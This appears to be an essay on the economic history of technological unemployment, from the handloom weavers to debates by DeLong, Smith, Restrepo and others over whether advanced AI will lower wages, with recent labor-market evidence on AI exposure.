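Handloom weavers are the usual example of workers ruined by machines, but for decades they lost pay more than jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers in cotton continued to earn about 120. Because prices also changed, a parliamentary committee in 1835 calculated how many pounds of food a weaver's weekly earnings could buy. The average across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds between 1818 and 1825.

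The number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and was still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s. Some stayed out of the factories because they disliked the discipline, but there were also few factory jobs, with only about 11,000 people weaving cotton in factories in 1820. An unemployment rate, if anyone had calculated one, would not have reflected most of the weavers' distress.

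The small number of factory weavers also raises doubt about whether the power loom caused the fall in handloom weavers' pay, as Acemoglu and Johnson argue. Their pay had already fallen by more than half before the power loom came into wide use in the 1820s. Overcrowding probably explains part of this early fall, because weaving was easy to learn and had attracted thousands of people when it paid well. Machines had contributed to the overcrowding indirectly by making yarn cheap.

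For the economy as a whole, Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that real wages rose little, if at all, until well into the 1820s and probably did not start growing steadily until the 1830s. The result depends on which prices and wages historians use. The estimates Acemoglu and Johnson compare for 1770 to 1833 range from a rise of 8 percent to one of 40 percent, which is still only about half a percent a year. The lowest estimate comes from a 2023 study that Mokyr co-wrote, which used agricultural wages.

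Acemoglu and Johnson largely agree with the 2015 article about wages. Their paper opens with the conventional wisdom that any increase in productivity is "ultimately" good for workers, at least on average. In a note to that sentence, they write that "the precise empirical meaning of 'ultimately' is important here" and quote, without criticism, Mokyr and colleagues' statement that wages did catch up with productivity, but by many estimates only after more than an average working lifetime. In a later note, they add that the weavers' decline lasted about that long even on the most favorable reading, though wages elsewhere may have recovered somewhat sooner. They also quote the article's remark that the trouble with factories was the quality of the work, not the quantity.

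Mokyr and colleagues differ more with Acemoglu and Johnson over why wages eventually rose. "The History of Technological Anxiety" emphasizes new products and the work that machines made more valuable. Acemoglu and Johnson agree that new tasks were essential, but date them mostly to the railways of the 1830s and the decades after 1850. They add that workers needed power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. They argue, following the historian E. P. Thompson, that factories weakened workers further by ending their control over their own time.

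Mokyr and colleagues also treat Ricardo's mistake as a warning to pessimists, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson think he was right to change his mind. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819, when the weavers were protesting, and served on a committee on the Poor Laws that heard that many workers could not earn a living. Nobody has found the moment he was persuaded, so the link to the weavers is a guess. But British wages over the next decade or so were closer to what he feared in 1821 than to what he had believed before.

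## Whether its reassurance carries over to advanced AI

Within months of the publication of "The History of Technological Anxiety", the economist Brad DeLong called it well written but said it failed to deal with the main question, in a September 24, 2015 post for Equitable Growth. He agreed that earlier machines had not made people redundant. He argued that every source of power since the horse, and every device for handling materials since the potter's wheel, needed something to keep it on course. Human brains were far better at this than anything else, so each machine that replaced muscles or fingers created more than enough work for brains.

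DeLong feared that computers would take over the control as well. He wrote that people would then have only their smiles and whatever brainwork computers could not yet do to offer. His one hope was that machines might lower the price of goods faster than they lowered the value of the typical worker's labor.

If DeLong is right, two centuries of reassuring history are little guide to machines that need no human controller. Mokyr and colleagues also relied on comparative advantage and new occupations in their argument about the future. But new occupations help workers only if employers would rather hire a person than a machine to do them.

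### The horse comparison

DeLong wished the article had discussed "peak horse", the point when the number of horses in America began to fall, which he recalled as being in the 1910s. Economists usually argue that firms adopt a machine only if it lowers costs, that lower costs mean lower prices, and that customers spend what they save on other things, which creates work for anyone the machine displaced. DeLong pointed out that this argument applies equally well to horses. He rewrote a sentence from the article to predict that "most horses will still have useful tasks to perform". Horses remained strong, fast and intelligent, but an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care.

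The economics blogger Noah Smith gave one of the fuller replies in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), arguing that people could keep good jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called this possible, not certain. In his account, horses lost out because they needed scarce resources that had other uses, mainly city land for stables and human labor to look after them. He ruled out food as the cause because calories became cheaper.

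People would face the same danger if AI's owners bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or food. Smith mentions two partial precedents: farm businesses that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households short, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine in nineteenth-century India. But he thinks the supply of chips, which people do not need to live, will probably limit AI before the supply of energy does, because chip factories keep getting more expensive.

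People also have political power, which horses lacked. Smith expects most governments to restrict AI's energy use or tax its owners rather than let people starve, and in 2026 he recommended some legal limit on data centers. This is a good answer to the fear that people will end up like horses, but it is less reassuring about jobs, since people protected this way may still earn very little. DeLong had asked what would happen to those who own no property. Mokyr and colleagues had a partial answer, which was that the state might have to supplement some wages.

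Another difference is that people are customers, and may prefer to deal with other people. Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on displacement and reinstatement, doubts that they would keep this preference if AI were very good. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and matches the best therapists in the world. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, or would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

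The historian Adam Tooze objects to historical comparisons more generally. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people unsettled by the present choose comparisons with a comforting ending, and so underestimate how new their situation is. He was writing about fascism, the Cold War and the comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project, and did not mention the 2015 article or jobs. His objection applies to any historical reassurance, though some analogies, such as the horse comparison, are frightening.

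### What machines could not do in 2015

DeLong's objection matters more as machines become able to do more brainwork. Mokyr and colleagues wrote in 2015 that routine tasks with little variation were the most likely to be mechanized, and that jobs were harder to mechanize when workers had to adjust constantly to new information and physical settings and coordinate their senses and movements precisely.

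The part about new information is much less convincing now than it was in 2015. AI systems now resolve customer-support requests and write software, tasks that involve constant adjustment to new information. Esposito and Zhang report that 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33 percent in mid-2024. In October 2026, 24 percent of businesses with employees used AI for some purpose.

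The fact that workers use AI does not show that it can replace them, and job postings suggest that for a while it mostly did not. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia of nearly all American job postings from 2019 to March 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, postings for routine roles fell by 13 percent, while those for analytical, technical and creative roles rose by 20 percent. This fits the 2015 article's account, in which machines do routine tasks and raise demand for complementary labor. According to *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, an MIT News notice of a June 2026 debate, Autor, who wrote the article's companion piece, still emphasizes that technology complements work as well as automating it. But the study's data end in March 2025, and AI has become much more capable since then.

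### Comparative advantage does not set the wage

"The History of Technological Anxiety" is right that machines cannot have a comparative advantage in everything. But they could still become more productive than people at every task (an absolute advantage), and people's comparative advantage in some tasks would then be a poor guide to their pay.

Suppose there are only two products, X and Y, and that an hour's work produces the following:

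| | X per hour | Y per hour | Y given up to make one X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If an AI is a hundred times as productive as a person in X and twenty times as productive in Y, the person gives up less X to produce each unit of Y than the AI does, and so has the comparative advantage in Y.

If an hour of AI costs $1, the AI can make each Y for one cent. Nobody will pay a person more than that for a Y, so someone who makes five an hour can earn at most $0.05 an hour. If computing power is so scarce that an hour of AI costs $1,000, each Y costs $10 to make with AI, and the same person can earn up to $50 an hour. The person's skill and comparative advantage are the same in both cases, so the difference in pay comes from the price of AI.

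A wage ceiling of five cents an hour would also undermine the article's reassurance about jobs. Everyone would still have a comparative advantage in some useful task, but that would not guarantee them a job, because few people would work for so little and a minimum wage would make it illegal to offer such low pay.

### Will computing power stay scarce?

Smith's optimism depends on AI remaining expensive to use. In one of his examples, an AI doctor using a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would mean giving up $1,000 of value, so the patient sees the human doctor. An essay on Econlib similarly argues that people keep working because time limits what they can do, while computing power limits AI.

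Many readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that cheaper AI would make society richer and a richer society would want more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses would rise without limit.

Restrepo's model gives a different result. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, and that computing power then grows without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and "supplementary" if the economy can. He suggests energy, food and science as examples of bottleneck work, while supplementary work might include hospitality, the arts and academic economics.

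In Restrepo's model, AI does every type of bottleneck task in the long run, though people may do some of them too. He explains that if only people did one of these tasks, their limited numbers would hold back the whole economy. He argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory of trade, which people often take to mean that each side should specialize completely. Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialize. A country with enough resources makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI is in that position in the model.

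Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the highest wage a person can earn is

W = A × C.

Here A is the output that one more unit of computing power produces, and C is the computing power needed to replace the person in the task where replacement takes the most. In the example above, replacing an hour of the person's work takes a hundredth of an AI-hour in X and a twentieth in Y, so C is a twentieth. The highest wage is therefore a twentieth of the price of an AI-hour, or $0.05 when that price is $1.

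Smith and Restrepo disagree about what happens to A. In Restrepo's model, each additional unit of computing power eventually adds the same amount to output as the one before, so A stops rising. Wages then level off while the economy keeps growing. He finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI, which is better than many pessimists expect, though some people's pay could still fall. But labor's share of income approaches zero as nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

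This could take a long time. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By these figures, computers have less than a thousandth of humanity's combined brainpower. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, people would keep a large share of income until computing power had grown enormously, but their share would fall sooner if it needed far fewer. Restrepo has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

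According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo's paper argues that most human work won't be automated because that work isn't important enough. Restrepo presents this only as a possibility. It is also less comforting than it sounds, because in his model people keep such work when so many can do it that their pay is too low to make automating it worthwhile.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose work Restrepo describes as complementary to his, are more pessimistic about what would happen if machines could do every task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they found that wages would collapse in that case, but could rise forever if there were always enough tasks too complex for machines. Wages could also fall before full automation if automation outpaced investment in new capital.

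Restrepo's theory supports the article's claim that people will have useful tasks. It conflicts with the article's other reassurance from history, that wages eventually caught up with productivity. If he is right, wages would permanently stop catching up. His model also treats energy and computing power as a single resource and leaves out land, so it cannot settle Smith's question of whether AI will price people out of things they need.

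### What the labor data show so far

Theories about AGI describe a distant outcome. Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, modeled the transition, when people still check AI's work. In their model, a firm uses AI for a task when computing power and human checking together cost less than having a person do it. For example, if workers earn $40 an hour and need 15 minutes to check AI's work on a task that would take them an hour, the computing power must cost less than $30.

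In the model, AI reduces the hours needed to make existing products and makes new products easier to start. Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency, along with a 25 percent reduction in the basic effort of starting a project. When firms could expand existing products immediately, paid hours barely fell. When expansion took time, a sudden improvement cut paid hours by 4.6 percent at once and wages by 9 percent. Hours recovered after about three years.

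When the improvement was instead spread over seven years, which they think is closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours fell by at most 0.23 percent and recovered in just under seven years. Whether hours ended up higher or lower in the long run depended on how much extra leisure people took as they grew richer. The simulations support the article's expectation that new work replaces old. But a single 50 percent improvement is small compared with what advanced AI might bring, and the need for human checking guarantees people some work.

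Esposito and Zhang then looked for these effects in American data on 72 industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that already existed when ChatGPT appeared shed jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment. That was no faster than in the preceding three years, and new workplaces added more jobs than these lost. Each additional standard deviation of exposure to language models was associated with a further loss of 1.1 percentage points, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the true difference could be zero or nearly 5 points.

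Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this result fits either a delayed effect or no effect. They expect any harm to appear first within occupations and in entry-level hiring, where industry totals would not show it.

Other researchers disagree about whether it has already appeared there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whose results Esposito and Zhang summarize, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. The data company Revelio Labs repeated the analysis with online profiles and put the gap at 20 percent by August 2026, compared with 7 percent for workers of all ages.

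By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used Danish administrative records and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. Their estimates ruled out changes larger than 2 percent two years after adoption.

Both findings could be correct. Denmark may differ from the United States, and two years may be too short for effects to appear. Firms could also keep their existing workers at the same pay while hiring fewer beginners, much as the English boot trade lost its artisans mainly because young men stopped entering it. In that case, the people who lose most from AI would be hard to find in studies of workers who already have jobs.

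There is also some evidence of new work. Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI can do more of the tasks. One of them, by Bena, Bian and Giannetti, also found growth in employment and wages in those industries. But the new firms tend to be smaller, and Esposito and Zhang found no corresponding rise in jobs at new workplaces in industries more exposed to AI.

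### Mokyr since the Nobel prize

Mokyr has become more confident about jobs than he was in the 2015 article. In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), published a month after his Nobel prize was announced, an interviewer asked him whether AI would be different from earlier technologies. He said the 2015 article's answer was "basically: No", though the article was more guarded than that.

He told Aventine that he was worried about a shortage of workers, not of jobs. Populations are aging, and people work far fewer hours over a lifetime than they did a century ago. For several decades, women entering the workforce made up for this, but he thinks that source has run out. He also repeated the argument that new occupations can't be foreseen, saying that his grandmother in 1910 could not have understood what a video game designer was.

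A shortage of workers could make the transition easier, because firms could use AI to fill vacancies instead of replacing people. But this doesn't answer DeLong's argument, because if AI can do the work, employers who are short of workers still won't pay people more than the AI costs. In the same interview, Mokyr also said it would be "rash and irresponsible" to predict how AI will change the world, which is hard to reconcile with his certainty about jobs.

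He is more worried about politics than about AI. He told Marketplace (2025) that if technology improves and institutions do not, more and more power goes to people likely to abuse it. In a November 10, 2026 interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, he again expressed more concern about institutions than about AI. His concerns included whether societies will keep tolerating heretical ideas and whether new firms can still challenge dominant ones. He called the investment in AI "something of a speculative bubble" but wanted faster progress anyway, because aging and climate change are urgent problems.

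Mokyr told Chicago Booth Review that nothing in the historical record suggests people will ever run out of ideas. That is a reply to economists such as Robert Gordon, who expect technological progress to slow down. DeLong, however, was concerned about what people without property will earn if progress doesn't slow down.
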